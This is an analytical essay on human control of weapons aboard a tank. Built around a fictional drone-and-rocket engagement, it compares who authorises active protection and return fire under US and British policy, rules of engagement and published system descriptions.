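# Human authorisation in a tank's engagement chain: what the commander approves and what the machine decides

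## The engagement chain and the two decisions inside the tank

An engagement chain is the sequence of steps from detecting a possible target to using force against it and checking the result. In a tank, people take some of these steps and machines take others. Authorisation is a decision, by a person entitled to make it, to permit force within stated limits. For a tank's own guns, that person is normally the commander. Some tanks also carry a defensive subsystem that uses sensors, a computer and countermeasures to stop incoming drones, rockets and missiles, often without waiting for the crew. A countermeasure is anything that stops a threat, such as jamming, an interceptor charge or gunfire. Drones have made this equipment more urgently needed, and Task & Purpose reports that the US Army's tank manual now puts drones at the centre of armour tactics.

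In this fictional engagement, a tank stands at the edge of a village, with infantry from its own side 30 m away. Its sensors detect two attack drones 600 m away, closing at 30 m/s, which will arrive in 20 seconds. While they are still in the air, someone in a building 300 m away fires a rocket at the tank. The rocket flies at 250 m/s and will hit in 1.2 seconds, during which the drones come only 36 m closer. The defensive subsystem responds to both the drones and the rocket, and selects the means itself. It then reports the rocket's launch point to the crew and requests the commander's approval for return fire, which is force against the people or the weapon behind the attack.

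Active protection systems detect a munition approaching a vehicle and destroy or divert it before impact. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *The Ethical and Legal Implications of Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, list them among existing autonomous weapons and give Trophy as their example. They count a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it.

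Stopping the rocket and shooting back at the building carry different risks. An interceptor charge may injure the infantry 30 m away, or the subsystem may bring down a friendly drone. Return fire may hit the wrong building, or hit the right building while a family is in the next room.

### The steps, and who takes them

Armies and lawyers divide the engagement chain, commonly called the "kill chain" in the military, in different ways. *FM 3-60*, the US Army's targeting manual of August 2023, has four steps: decide, detect, deliver and assess. The International Committee of the Red Cross identifies four "critical functions" of a weapon, which *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), by the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, lists as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. The US Army also has a separate training circular for crews and small units.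 According to Soldier Systems' *US Army Releases TC 3-20.31-040 Direct Fire Kill Chain*, it is meant to give everyone who fires a direct-fire weapon one standard process, partly to reduce fratricide and collateral damage.

Eight steps are enough to show where the work passes between people and machines in the fictional tank.

| Step | What it involves | Stopping the drones and the rocket | Return fire at the launch point |
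|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Noticing that something is there | Subsystem | Subsystem, which traces the rocket's path back to a launch point |
| Track | Following its position and movement | Subsystem | Subsystem passes on the location; commander and gunner then hold it in their sights |
| Classify | Sorting it by kind | Subsystem: drone, rocket or harmless object | Commander and gunner: a window, a launcher, a person |
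| Identify | Establishing whose it is and whether the crew may attack it | Subsystem, by rules that people set earlier | Commander |
| Decide | Permitting force | People, before the attack, by switching on automatic mode | Commander |
| Choose the weapon | Matching a means to the target | Subsystem | Commander |
| Fire | Using the weapon | Subsystem | Gunner, on the commander's order |
| Assess | Checking the result | Subsystem, and the crew if there is time | Commander and gunner |

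People decide at different points in the two columns. In return fire, the commander decides after identifying the target. In the interception, people decided before there was a target for the sensors to detect, when they set which threats the subsystem should stop and switched it to automatic. *FM 3-60* puts "decide" before "detect", which fits the interception better than the return fire.

British officials and campaigners already disagreed in 2013 about whether a decision made that early counts as human control. In June of that year, a minister told Parliament that a limited number of defensive systems could operate in automatic mode, but that a person was always involved in setting the parameters (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). Two months earlier, Article 36, a British organisation that works for legal and policy controls on weapons, had accepted in *Killer Robots*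 (2013) that people would always set some parameters, even for fully autonomous weapons, but argued that this was not enough.

Its objection seems weaker for the rocket than for the drones. An object approaching the tank at 250 m/s is a danger whoever fired it, so a rule to stop such objects leaves people little to judge about the target. But a small aircraft flying at 30 m/s might belong to the infantry next to the tank. A rule that treats every approaching drone as hostile excludes that possibility in advance, though someone looking at the drone might have judged it friendly.

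The machine also plays a part in the return-fire column, because it supplies the launch point. The launch point is a cue, a location that one system passes to a weapon or crew member so that they can aim or look there. If the cue is wrong by one house, the commander can take every later step with care and still attack the wrong people. The Washington think tank CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when and what to strike is a weapon system in its own right. The fictional subsystem does only part of that for return fire. It proposes a location and leaves the rest to the crew, but its proposal determines which building the commander looks at.

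The commander's role is mainly to identify the target. The U.S. Army's *TC 3-20.31-120, Gunnery* (2025), an article on how instructors should word the orders in tank gunnery exercises, explains that the tank commander must positively identify the threat before giving the command that starts the firing. The Army describes this as a guard against fratricide and a range-safety measure. The article also shows that, even without automation, people make some choices before the target appears. A full fire command names the weapon or ammunition, but the instructor omits that element when the crew already has orders about which round to carry ready.

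### Two arrangements that sound the same

"The commander approves and the subsystem chooses" is a natural summary of the fictional tank. It also describes a tank that works quite differently.

The table shows two parallel decisions about different uses of force against different targets. The subsystem automatically chooses how to stop the drones and the rocket, without the commander's involvement during the attack. Return fire at the building requires the commander's separate approval, and the subsystem provides only the cue.

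In a release arrangement, both decisions concern the same use of force. The commander gives one approval, and the subsystem then decides how to carry it out. Suppose the screen shows two drones and the commander takes 5 seconds to approve. The drones are now 450 m away and 15 seconds from the tank, and the subsystem chooses which to deal with first and how. It could handle return fire in the same way. The commander approves an attack on the launch point, and the machine picks the aim point, the length of the burst and the gun, either the main gun or a remote weapon station (a smaller gun outside the vehicle that the crew aims from inside through cameras). If the launch point is in a building, the choice of gun may matter as much to anyone else inside as the approval did.

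Soldiers already release one another in this way. In the Army's gunnery script, a notional senior leader describes the targets, may state an order of attack such as "most dangerous first", sets conditions, and then lets the crew engage once it has met them. A crew that shoots the less dangerous target first receives no penalty beyond the time it loses. But the tank commander must still identify the threat before firing, whereas a machine given the same freedom has only whatever check its designers gave it.

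Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss "boxed autonomy", a policy close to the release arrangement, in which people set the type of target, the area and the period of time, and the weapon selects and attacks targets within those limits. They think it suits targets that planners know in advance and can locate with confidence, but they worry that after activation civilians may enter the box or the situation may change unexpectedly. This is likely at the edge of a village. A short release reduces the problem because less can change in 15 seconds than in the several hours for which the Harpy NG, the loitering munition in their example, can patrol its area.

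The rocket's speed limits the release arrangement, because a commander who needs 5 seconds to approve an interception takes more than four times as long as the rocket's whole flight. The commander would have to approve the interception before anyone fired, and that approval would cover every rocket that arrived while it remained in force. The approval would then be a setting, and the release arrangement would have become the automatic defence used in the parallel arrangement.

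### Consent, veto and operation without supervision

A simple way to tell the possible forms of control apart is to ask what the machine does if the commander does nothing.

Under consent, the machine acts only if a person says yes. Under a veto, it acts unless a person says no in time. Without supervision, it acts on its settings alone, with nobody in a position to say yes or no. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief uses the customary names for these arrangements, which are human in the loop, human on the loop and human out of the loop. If the commander of the fictional tank looks away for 20 seconds, a subsystem that needs consent lets both drones arrive, while one subject only to a veto engages them. For return fire, a veto is the riskier arrangement. If the commander doesn't respond, the tank fires into a building that nobody in the crew has looked at, whereas under consent it holds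 fire and whoever fired the rocket may get another shot.

Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a finer scale from Noel Sharkey, with five levels of increasing autonomy. At the first level, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them. The third level is consent, where the program selects the target and a person must approve. The fourth is veto. At the fifth, the program proceeds on goals that people set at planning or activation. The lower levels matter for return fire because the design of the screen can move the commander from one to another. If the subsystem gives only a direction and the crew searches for the launcher, a person still selects the target. If it draws a box round one window and asks for approval, the program has selected the target and the commander can only accept or refuse it.

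A veto also depends on having enough time to use it. Suppose the crew has a switch that stops the defensive subsystem. Against the drones, the commander has up to 20 seconds to see that one of them is friendly and use the switch. Against the rocket, the commander has 1.2 seconds, less the time the countermeasure needs, which seems too short for anyone to notice the threat, judge it and cancel the response. In practice, then, the subsystem operates without supervision against the rocket, even if its manual describes a veto. Amoroso and Tamburrini raise this concern about faster offensive weapons, warning that supervision of decisions made at superhuman speed may become perfunctory and leave only the illusion of control.

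So within half a minute, the tank's commander may have to consent before it returns fire, have a usable veto over its response to the drones, and have no effective supervision of its response to the rocket. No single label covers all three. People who hear that the tank keeps a "human in the loop" will assume that a person approved the interceptor charge that went off near the infantry, while those who hear "autonomous weapon" will assume that it fires at buildings by itself. The U.S. Department of Defense's policy directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), avoids part of this difficulty by governing autonomous and semi-autonomous *functions* in weapon systems, including those on crewed armed platforms. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive, and Senator Gallego (2026) has written to the Pentagon with concerns about a hasty one. Just Security's *The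 Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for using the update to tighten the definitions, because people routinely conflate terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", which can lead to dangerous oversights in deployment.

Ukraine's forces show the same mixture on a larger scale, so neither "in the loop" nor "on the loop" describes them as a whole. According to The Cipher Brief, their Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 Russian assets a week, and people validate the targets and allocate the munitions. Their Octopus interceptor drone is designed to destroy incoming drones without approval for each intercept.

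The label "defensive" covers quite different systems. Amoroso and Tamburrini regard automatic air defences as hardly problematic, quoting reasons given by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which is otherwise critical of autonomous weapons. Such systems repeat a small set of actions in predictable and fairly uncluttered surroundings, from a fixed base (a ship counts as one), with little risk to civilians and with people constantly watching and ready to shut them down. The fictional subsystem also has a small set of actions, but it is on a moving vehicle next to a village, with soldiers on foot inside the area where its countermeasures take effect, so the verdict on air defences does not automatically apply to it.

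### Meaningful human control

Critics most often judge such cases by meaningful human control, the contested idea that people must have enough understanding, time and power over a weapon to be responsible for what it does. UNIDIR credits Article 36 with coining the term in the April 2013 paper that opposed the British reliance on parameters. Article 36 asked for control over each individual attack, with three requirements: the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects; a person must take a positive action to start the attack; and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control has to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". The fictional tank illustrates a difficulty UNIDIR raised, which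 is whether the control should be over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack, and whether every stage of the chain needs it equally. For the return fire, the question is whether a commander who has a launch point on the screen and a request to approve knows enough about that building to be doing more than pressing the button. For the interception, no one in the tank takes a positive action after the rocket leaves the building, so the question is whether switching the subsystem on beforehand, with infantry 30 m away, counts as one.

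## Authority given before the attack: policy, orders and system settings

The fictional subsystem stops the rocket with permission that people gave hours, months or years earlier. Defence officials decided that the army could own a weapon that fires without a person approving each shot. A headquarters decided when its units could shoot and at what. The commander then switched the subsystem on, with infantry 30 m away. In principle, people at each level can narrow the permission they receive but can't widen it, so a commander may turn off a mode that policy allows but may not turn on one that it forbids.

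### What national policy lets a weapon do alone

The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself, a definition similar to Amoroso and Tamburrini's. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that the operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

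Under the department's narrow definition, a particular flight of enemy aircraft is a "specific group", but a type of aircraft is not. If the tank's commander marks the two drones on the screen and lets the subsystem deal with them, the subsystem is working semi-autonomously, even though it chooses which to stop first and when to fire. If the commander sets the same subsystem before the attack to stop any drone that approaches, it is working autonomously, because the commander has approved a class of targets and the subsystem selects the individual drones. Passing the launch point to the crew is also semi-autonomous, as long as the crew still decides whether to attack it.

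The boundary can become unclear once the targets move. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation, which scatters in the 20 minutes before the swarm arrives. It isn't clear whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one. The fictional tank's approval lasts only 15 seconds, but a third drone could still join the two that the commander marked. Under the department's definition, the approval wouldn't cover the third drone because no operator selected it. To stay within the approval, the subsystem would have to tell that drone apart from the other two.

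Designers of all these weapons must leave the people who command and operate them "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when and how to use force. The department doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said at the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the setting. The requirement doesn't oblige a person to approve each shot, so a commander's or operator's judgment while setting up the weapon may be enough.

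Some of the department's other requirements are easier to check. The screen must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator.

### The exemption for defending a crewed vehicle

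An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice, before formal development and again before the forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before development, the reviewers must verify that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to non-targets, which would include the infantry in the case of the fictional tank.

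A tank's defensive subsystem can be exempt from both reviews. The department exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend a vehicle with people on board. These weapons must select and engage only materiel (equipment, not people), and only for local defence against attacks that are time-critical or numerous enough to overwhelm the defence. A rocket 1.2 seconds from impact is certainly time-critical, and two drones 20 seconds away probably are too.

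The exemption depends on supervision, which the department defines by how the system is designed. A subsystem with a switch that stops it seems to qualify, even if no crew could reach the switch before the rocket hit. This is a weakness in the rule, because the exemption is most justified against the fastest threats, when crews have the least opportunity to supervise.

Exempt weapons still go through realistic testing and a legal review, and officials must record why the exemption applies, before development and again before fielding. These weapons do not need a decision by senior people outside the programme, who would otherwise check specifically for risks to non-targets. The exemption seems reasonable for a ship at sea with nobody near it, but it is harder to defend for a vehicle that works beside soldiers on foot.

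The exemption also covers only the interception of the rocket. If an engineer connected the subsystem to the tank's remote weapon station and let it fire by itself at whoever launched the rocket, its targets would be people, and the Army would need both senior approvals. The department also tells commanders in the field not to use or modify an exempt weapon in that way without specific approval, so a crew could breach national policy just by selecting such a mode.

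The reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) urged the department to make its reviews transparent and to limit waivers. It also pointed out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

### Changes to American policy in 2026

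The 2023 text may soon be replaced. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June and says it could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. The 90 days ran out on 3 September, but no public report of a new version had appeared by early October.

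That silence is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because the Pentagon doesn't announce every revision of this kind. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a new edition of the American doctrine on choosing targets that officials approved in April 2026 without telling the public. One chapter describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it, and says that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. When asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The department already allows one weapon to fire at rockets by itself, so the reply seems to hold only if stopping a rocket doesn't count as a critical decision.

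The Pentagon has also shortened the reviews that remain. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, its head, Pete Hegseth, signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to get counter-drone weapons to troops faster. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of receiving the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and the same use unless a material change creates new risk. The memorandum does not change the rules on operational use.

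These quicker reviews are a large part of the scrutiny an exempt weapon gets before anyone uses it, so it matters a lot what officials accept as "the same use". A counter-drone gun that is safe on the perimeter of an air base, with empty ground in front of it, may not be safe at the edge of a village. If officials treat both as "defence against drones", nobody has to consider the difference before a crew takes the gun to the village.

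### The British alternative

British policy is based on a principle and doesn't use the American categories. *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, which Royal Holloway researcher Watts submitted to a parliamentary inquiry in April 2023, quotes the Ministry of Defence's 2022 commitment to oppose systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". The ministry's definition of autonomous weapons, since withdrawn, covered only machines that could understand "higher-level intent". Watts objected that perhaps no machine could meet this requirement and recommended a definition closer to the American one, though he also calls the American standard of human judgment ambiguous and possibly elastic.

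The same gun can fall into different categories under the two definitions. Phalanx, which protects some British ships, can detect, track and engage incoming missiles by itself in its automatic mode. That makes it an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but British doctrine called it "automated".

"Lifecycle" is the most important word in the British commitment because it allows officials to count the engineer who wrote the list of threats, and the soldier who switched the system on, as human involvement. The minister who relied on parameters in 2013 took much the same position. Article 36 would presumably reply that people can be involved during the lifecycle but not at the moment when infantry are standing somewhere dangerous.

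The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) quotes a more recent British armed forces minister, who argued that a human must be in the loop and that it must be possible to take the human out when required. These demands can be compatible for the fictional tank if the minister wants a human to approve return fire and the system to act automatically against rockets, though the article treats them as contradictory. A commander can't tell whether this is what the policy means unless it states which functions it covers.

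### Rules of engagement

Policy governs what an army may field. Rules of engagement are orders stating when, against whom and within what limits a force may use its weapons. They can change between operations, or even overnight.

Under the standing rules of the US armed forces, commanders always have the right and obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the unit or others it has orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, though under these rules "imminent" doesn't have to mean immediate. A senior authority can also declare an enemy force hostile. Soldiers may then attack it once they have identified it, without waiting for it to threaten anyone.

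The rocket in the fictional engagement is a hostile act in progress. It also entitles the commander to act in self-defence against whoever fired it, within the legal limits on return fire. Authority to engage the drones is harder to establish because they haven't attacked anything yet. If higher headquarters has declared the enemy's forces hostile, a drone is a lawful target once someone identifies it as the enemy's. If nobody knows whose it is, permission to stop it depends on hostile intent, which someone has to infer from its behaviour.

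To judge whether a drone is hostile, a person could use a radio message, the drone's shape or what the infantry said they were about to do. The subsystem has mainly a track, which gives the drone's position, speed and heading. Engineers therefore have to replace hostile intent with something the sensors can measure, such as "closing on the vehicle from less than 600 m". But when a drone is returning from 600 m away to infantry 30 m to one side of the tank, its heading is within about three degrees of that of a drone aimed at the tank.

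The Department of Defense makes the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon responsible for following the rules of engagement, which includes keeping its settings in line with those rules. Suppose headquarters learns that friendly infantry have begun to fly the same model of drone as the enemy, and orders crews to confirm by eye before they shoot at one. A gunner can obey at once, but the subsystem keeps applying the old rule until somebody changes a setting. If it has no setting that makes it wait for visual confirmation by a person, the crew has to take it out of automatic mode.

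### Hold, tight and free

Air-defence units work under a weapon control order as well, a standing order that states how freely they may fire at aircraft. American and NATO forces use three:

- **Weapons hold** permits fire only in self-defence or on a specific order from the proper authority.
- **Weapons tight** permits fire only at targets that someone has positively identified as hostile.
- **Weapons free** permits fire at any target that nobody has positively identified as friendly.

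Under tight, an unknown drone becomes a target only when somebody shows that it is hostile, but under free it is a target until somebody shows that it is friendly. The table applies the orders to three drones near the fictional tank.

| Order | Known enemy drone flying past | Unknown drone flying past | Unknown drone attacking the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | No, unless ordered | No, unless ordered | Yes, in self-defence |
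| Tight | Yes | No | Yes, in self-defence |
| Free | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column is the same throughout because all three orders, including "hold", preserve the right to fire in self-defence. An active protection system that responds only to objects about to hit its own vehicle could stay on under any of them. A machine gun that automatically shoots at drones several hundred metres away needs more care, because many of those drones will be flying past or hovering, and whether the gun may fire at them depends on the order in force.

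Higher air-defence commanders normally set the order, and a subordinate may make it stricter but not looser. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Joint Air Defence* (2003, withdrawn in 2019) describes how their priorities change as a war develops, from early warning and air policing, through selective engagement under strict rules of engagement, to destroying as much of the enemy's air force as possible while limiting friendly losses. Weapons free suits the last of these stages, and it works best when few friendly aircraft are about or when they identify themselves electronically. Most small drones don't identify themselves this way, and friendly infantry may launch one at any time.

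A tank crew must also carry out three possible orders with whatever settings the subsystem provides. If the only settings are "on" and "off", and "on" means firing at every drone within range, the crew can carry out weapons free exactly but cannot carry out weapons tight. Under weapons tight, the subsystem must either meet a standard that headquarters accepts for identifying drones as hostile or leave the identification to a person.

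### Settings in the vehicle

Suppose the fictional tank has four controls. The first switches the subsystem on. The second sets it to automatic mode, in which it fires by itself, or supervised mode, in which it shows the crew each threat and lets them veto the shot if there is time. (Manufacturers use these labels differently, and under the American directive the automatic mode would count as "supervised" if the crew can stop it.) The other two let the commander close a sector, so that the subsystem never fires in that direction, or put a sector on standby, so that the subsystem keeps monitoring it but doesn't fire there until someone reactivates it.

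Sectors and standby matter most when soldiers are outside the vehicle. In September 2022, the US Army asked soldiers for their views on Iron Fist, an Israeli active protection system, fitted to the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, reports in *Active Protection System (APS) for Abrams and Bradley* that the senior non-commissioned officers wanted the Bradley's commander to be able to select individual protection zones and put them on standby while soldiers got in and out. They also wanted an alert when something narrowly missed the vehicle, so that the crew could target the threat.

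The testing office observed the event but wasn't using it to assess Iron Fist, which still had deficiencies in its other tests. The office recommended that the Army consider building the soldiers' suggestions into the production version. Some experienced soldiers who would command these vehicles found the choice between "on" and "off" too crude, but their opinions at one event can't show how often the problem arises.

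The fictional tank can illustrate their reasoning. Suppose it faces north, towards the building, and the infantry are 30 m to the east. If the commander can only switch off the whole subsystem, protecting the infantry from the interceptor charge leaves the tank exposed to the rocket from the north. With selectable zones, the commander can put the right-hand side on standby and keep the front active. The tank is still exposed to a rocket from the east, and the infantry would be standing between the tank and the launcher.

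A zone on standby can also end up in the wrong place. If the zones are fixed to the hull and the driver turns the tank to face east, the standby zone on the right now covers the south, and the infantry to the east are in front of the tank, in an active zone. The commander's choice was right before the turn, but the commander would have to notice the change and choose again while also directing the driver. Zones fixed to the ground would avoid this problem, but they would be wrong as soon as the infantry moved.

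The Lieber Institute's article proposes a way to keep such decisions current. It argues that commanders can no longer approve every engagement and should be held responsible for the choices they can make at human speed. On Aegis warships, commanders already choose among preset firing programs instead of approving each intercept. For attack drones, the article suggests adding a map on which commanders would grade each area by risk and set a limit on autonomy there, with an expiry time. When the limit expired or the drone crossed a boundary, the drone would switch to its most restrictive mode. An investigator could later ask who drew the boundary and whether it was right at the time.

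An expiry time would suit a tank less well than an attack drone, which can safely default to its restrictive mode because it kills nobody if it doesn't attack. When a tank's automatic mode expires, the crew loses the interceptor's automatic protection against rockets, whereas when standby expires, the interceptor becomes active again, perhaps while infantry are still alongside. The commander would therefore at least need a warning before either change. The article also concedes that choosing programs in advance suits ships partly because they move slowly and have many people for each machine. A tank has a crew of only three or four and can pass from open fields to a street full of soldiers in a few minutes.

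### Casey's company of automatic guns

*Fighting Autonomy with Autonomy* (Casey, 2025), a US Army article from December 2025, shows how many of these earlier decisions can go unseen. Casey, an armour officer in the Kansas Army National Guard, opens with a fictional scene in a company of tanks and Bradleys whose remote weapon stations search the sky by themselves. One station spots several drones and marks them in orange. On another tank, a sergeant reaches for the joystick. He has an override button but isn't sure whether to use it, and he briefly wonders whether the drones are friendly. Then he sees on his digital map that they're in the wrong place to be friendly. The markings turn red and his machine gun opens fire. Twelve vehicles begin shooting almost together, before anyone has made a radio call, and the drones are gone in less than two minutes.

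No one in the scene gives an order to fire, yet the guns could not have fired as they did unless people had made several decisions beforehand. Casey shows some of them, and the others follow from what happens:

- Someone put the guns in a mode that let them fire without an order.
- Someone decided what evidence would turn a marking from orange to red.
- The battalion chose to face east, and set a passage point, a place where its own drones cross the front line on their way out.
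- Someone linked the vehicles, so that one gun's detection could bring the whole company's guns to bear.
- Someone ruled out firing over friendly positions. A lieutenant's gun stays silent for this reason, because his tank is behind other vehicles.
- The battalion decided to keep radio traffic to a minimum so that the enemy couldn't locate it.

Under the radio plan, anyone who recognised the drones as friendly would have had to break radio silence to warn the other eleven crews, a side effect Casey doesn't discuss. The lieutenant in the scene decides against using the radio at all.

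Casey also never mentions a weapon control order, although whether the guns may fire in this scene depends on one. Some of the drones are hovering when the guns fire, so self-defence alone may not justify firing at them under weapons hold. The sergeant learns from his map that the drones are not where friendly drones should be. That is enough to fire under weapons free, but under weapons tight someone would need positive grounds for calling the drones hostile. Being in the wrong place would count as such grounds only if headquarters had ordered that it did.

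The scene describes proposed equipment. Casey notes that today's stations need direct control by a crew member, and he doubts that even a skilled gunner could handle dozens of fast drones. He wants software that finds and engages them while soldiers supervise. Under the 2023 directive, the Army could probably develop this without senior review, since the exemption covers networked defence of crewed vehicles against materiel. The same gun can kill people, however, so the exemption would apply only while the software targeted drones. Casey also suggests that small teams of soldiers could write the software and "fail early". They could do that on a range, but the directive would still require rigorous testing and a legal review before anyone relied on the result.

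This arrangement relies heavily on passage points, which guns and crews use to tell friendly drones from hostile ones. Casey worries that the enemy will watch for them. If a unit always brings its drones home over the same spot, an observer can learn where a hostile drone could approach without looking suspicious, perhaps until it is too late to shoot. He recommends having at least five points for returning drones and switching points each time a drone returns, in an order published daily like a password. Alternatively, he suggests sending drones on one-way trips.

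His scheme makes the enemy's task harder, but it also gives the unit's own information more chances to go out of date. Each vehicle can carry the day's list, but working out which point is in use also requires a correct count of the drones that have come back. If one tank misses a return, its count will put the next drone at point 2 while the rest of the battalion is using point 3. From that tank, a friendly drone arriving at point 3 will look hostile, and an enemy drone at point 2 will look friendly. Unless somebody corrects the count, the tank will stay one point behind for the rest of the day.

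In a linked company, one tank's outdated list may cause other tanks to fire on a friendly drone. If the twelve tanks share only the drone's position and each checks it against its own list, only the tank with the old list fires. If they also share the classification, that tank's error can cause all twelve to fire. The sergeant's override might not help even if he had time to use it, because he decides by looking at his map. If the map uses the same old list as the gun, he will see a drone in the wrong place and let the gun fire.

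## How the defensive subsystem chooses its response

Once the commander has switched on automatic mode, the crew has no part in stopping an incoming rocket. In about a second, the subsystem must detect the rocket, work out where it is going, and choose and launch a countermeasure. Rafael and Elbit, the Israeli companies that make the active protection systems Trophy and Iron Fist, keep many details secret, but published descriptions cover the main steps.

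### From detection to interception

Trophy has radar antennas around the turret. According to Leonardo DRS's *TROPHY Active Protection and Hostile Fire Detection System for Armored Vehicles* (2022), a data sheet from Rafael's American partner, the radar first detects and classifies an incoming object. The computer then tracks it, calculates how to intercept it and alerts the crew. If the object endangers the vehicle, the system launches a countermeasure, a group of small metal slugs that an explosive charge shapes and throws into the object's path. Trophy also reports the type of weapon and the place it came from. The crew receives the alert before the launch, but the published sequence has no step in which anyone approves the shot.

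Iron Fist combines radars with infrared cameras. Once the system has identified a threat, it switches from searching to tracking and loads data into the interceptor's fuse, which sets the moment of the explosion, according to a company presentation at a conference on armoured vehicles that Valpolini reports in *Elbit Systems Iron Fist*. Elbit considers this timing even more important than the horizontal direction of the shot. Most anti-tank warheads pierce armour with a narrow jet of metal, and the interceptor has to explode at the right moment to disrupt the jet or prevent it from forming.

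Whether an unguided rocket will hit depends mostly on geometry. If someone 300 m away aims at the middle of the fictional tank but is off by 1 degree, the rocket passes about 5 m from the aim point and misses. Leonardo DRS says that Trophy ignores such rockets, which saves ammunition and reduces the risk of collateral damage.

That rule also means the system protects only its own vehicle. A rocket fired about 6 degrees to one side of the fictional tank would reach the infantry 30 m away, and a subsystem with this rule would let it pass. Letting it pass may be right, since an interceptor launched across the infantry's position could hurt them too. But the designers decided whom to protect when they defined a threat as something that will hit the tank.

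Drones are harder to judge because they can turn. A drone that is heading well to one side of the tank at 600 m can still hit it, so its predicted path means little until it is close. To stop the drone earlier, the subsystem has to act on weaker evidence, such as the drone getting closer, which a friendly drone may also do.

### How much time a person has

For the rocket, the time left for a person depends on how quickly the countermeasure works. Elbit claims, according to Valpolini, that Iron Fist can stop a rocket-propelled grenade fired from 50 m away. The fictional rocket, at 250 m/s, would cover that distance in 0.2 seconds. If the fictional subsystem is as fast, it can wait until 1.0 second after the launch and still stop the rocket. Even a veto would come too late, since it might take 2 seconds for someone already watching the screen.

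The drones leave more time. Suppose the tank's gun needs 4 seconds to turn, aim and fire, and must finish while the drone is still 120 m away. The gun then has to start turning within 12 seconds of detection. If the shot misses, the drone is 4 seconds from the tank, and the subsystem must launch an interceptor charge half a second before impact.

| Countermeasure | Time left for a person | Consent (5 s) | Veto (2 s) |
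|---|---|---|---|
| Gun against a drone | 12 s | Possible | Possible |
| Interceptor against a drone that the gun missed | 3.5 s | Too late | Possible |
| Interceptor against the rocket | 1.0 s | Too late | Too late |

A crew that could consent to the first shot at a drone may only be able to veto the second. The commander could avoid this by approving both shots at the start, but the infantry might move before the second is fired.

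Better sensors can give the crew more time to respond to drones. Elbit says Iron Fist can detect a drone at around 1.5 km, which at 30 m/s would give the crew 50 seconds instead of 20. Better sensors can't do the same for the rocket, because the attacker chooses how close to get before firing. From 100 m away, the fictional rocket would arrive in 0.4 seconds.

### Jamming, guns and interceptors

Countermeasures are either "soft-kill", which mislead a threat or disrupt its guidance, for example by jamming or smoke, or "hard-kill", which physically strike or blast it. The type of threat rules out some countermeasures. For example, jamming has no effect on an unguided rocket.

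MUSS, the soft-kill system in service on Germany's Puma infantry fighting vehicle, makes a simple version of this choice. Shephard Media's *Active vehicle protection comes to the forefront as Trophy and Iron Fist* reports that MUSS detects an approaching anti-tank missile and can jam its guidance. If the missile resists jamming, MUSS can launch smoke to confuse it instead. The choice is largely technical because neither option sends bullets or fragments towards anyone.

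Valpolini reports that Elbit regards Iron Fist's interceptor as a last resort, for use after electronic jamming, then lasers and then the vehicle's remote weapon station have failed. One reason to save interceptors is that the system holds so few. The version he describes has two launchers with two barrels each, so if it started fully loaded and used one interceptor per threat, it would have none left for a fifth threat until someone reloaded it.

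This order also affects which bystanders are at risk. If the fictional tank uses its gun first, stray rounds may fall in the village, whereas if it waits and uses the interceptor, the explosion happens close to the tank and the infantry. An engineer who puts the gun first to save interceptors therefore moves some of the risk from the soldiers to the villagers, perhaps without considering either group.

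The US Army has worked on a common controller for choices like these. Its Modular Active Protection System is a framework for combining sensors, soft-kill and hard-kill countermeasures from different manufacturers, and the Army calls it a long-term way to standardise how it fits protection systems to vehicles. Defense News' *Lockheed set to integrate base kit for US Army's combat vehicle protection* names several products that the Army and its partners prepared for trials with the controller, including Iron Fist and three soft-kill systems. Lockheed Martin's *Open Architecture Controller Gives Army New Flexibility for Armored Vehicle Protection* (2015) claims that the company's controller allows "autonomous or semi-autonomous" detection and defeat of threats. If so, the same equipment could require the crew's approval on one vehicle and operate automatically on another.

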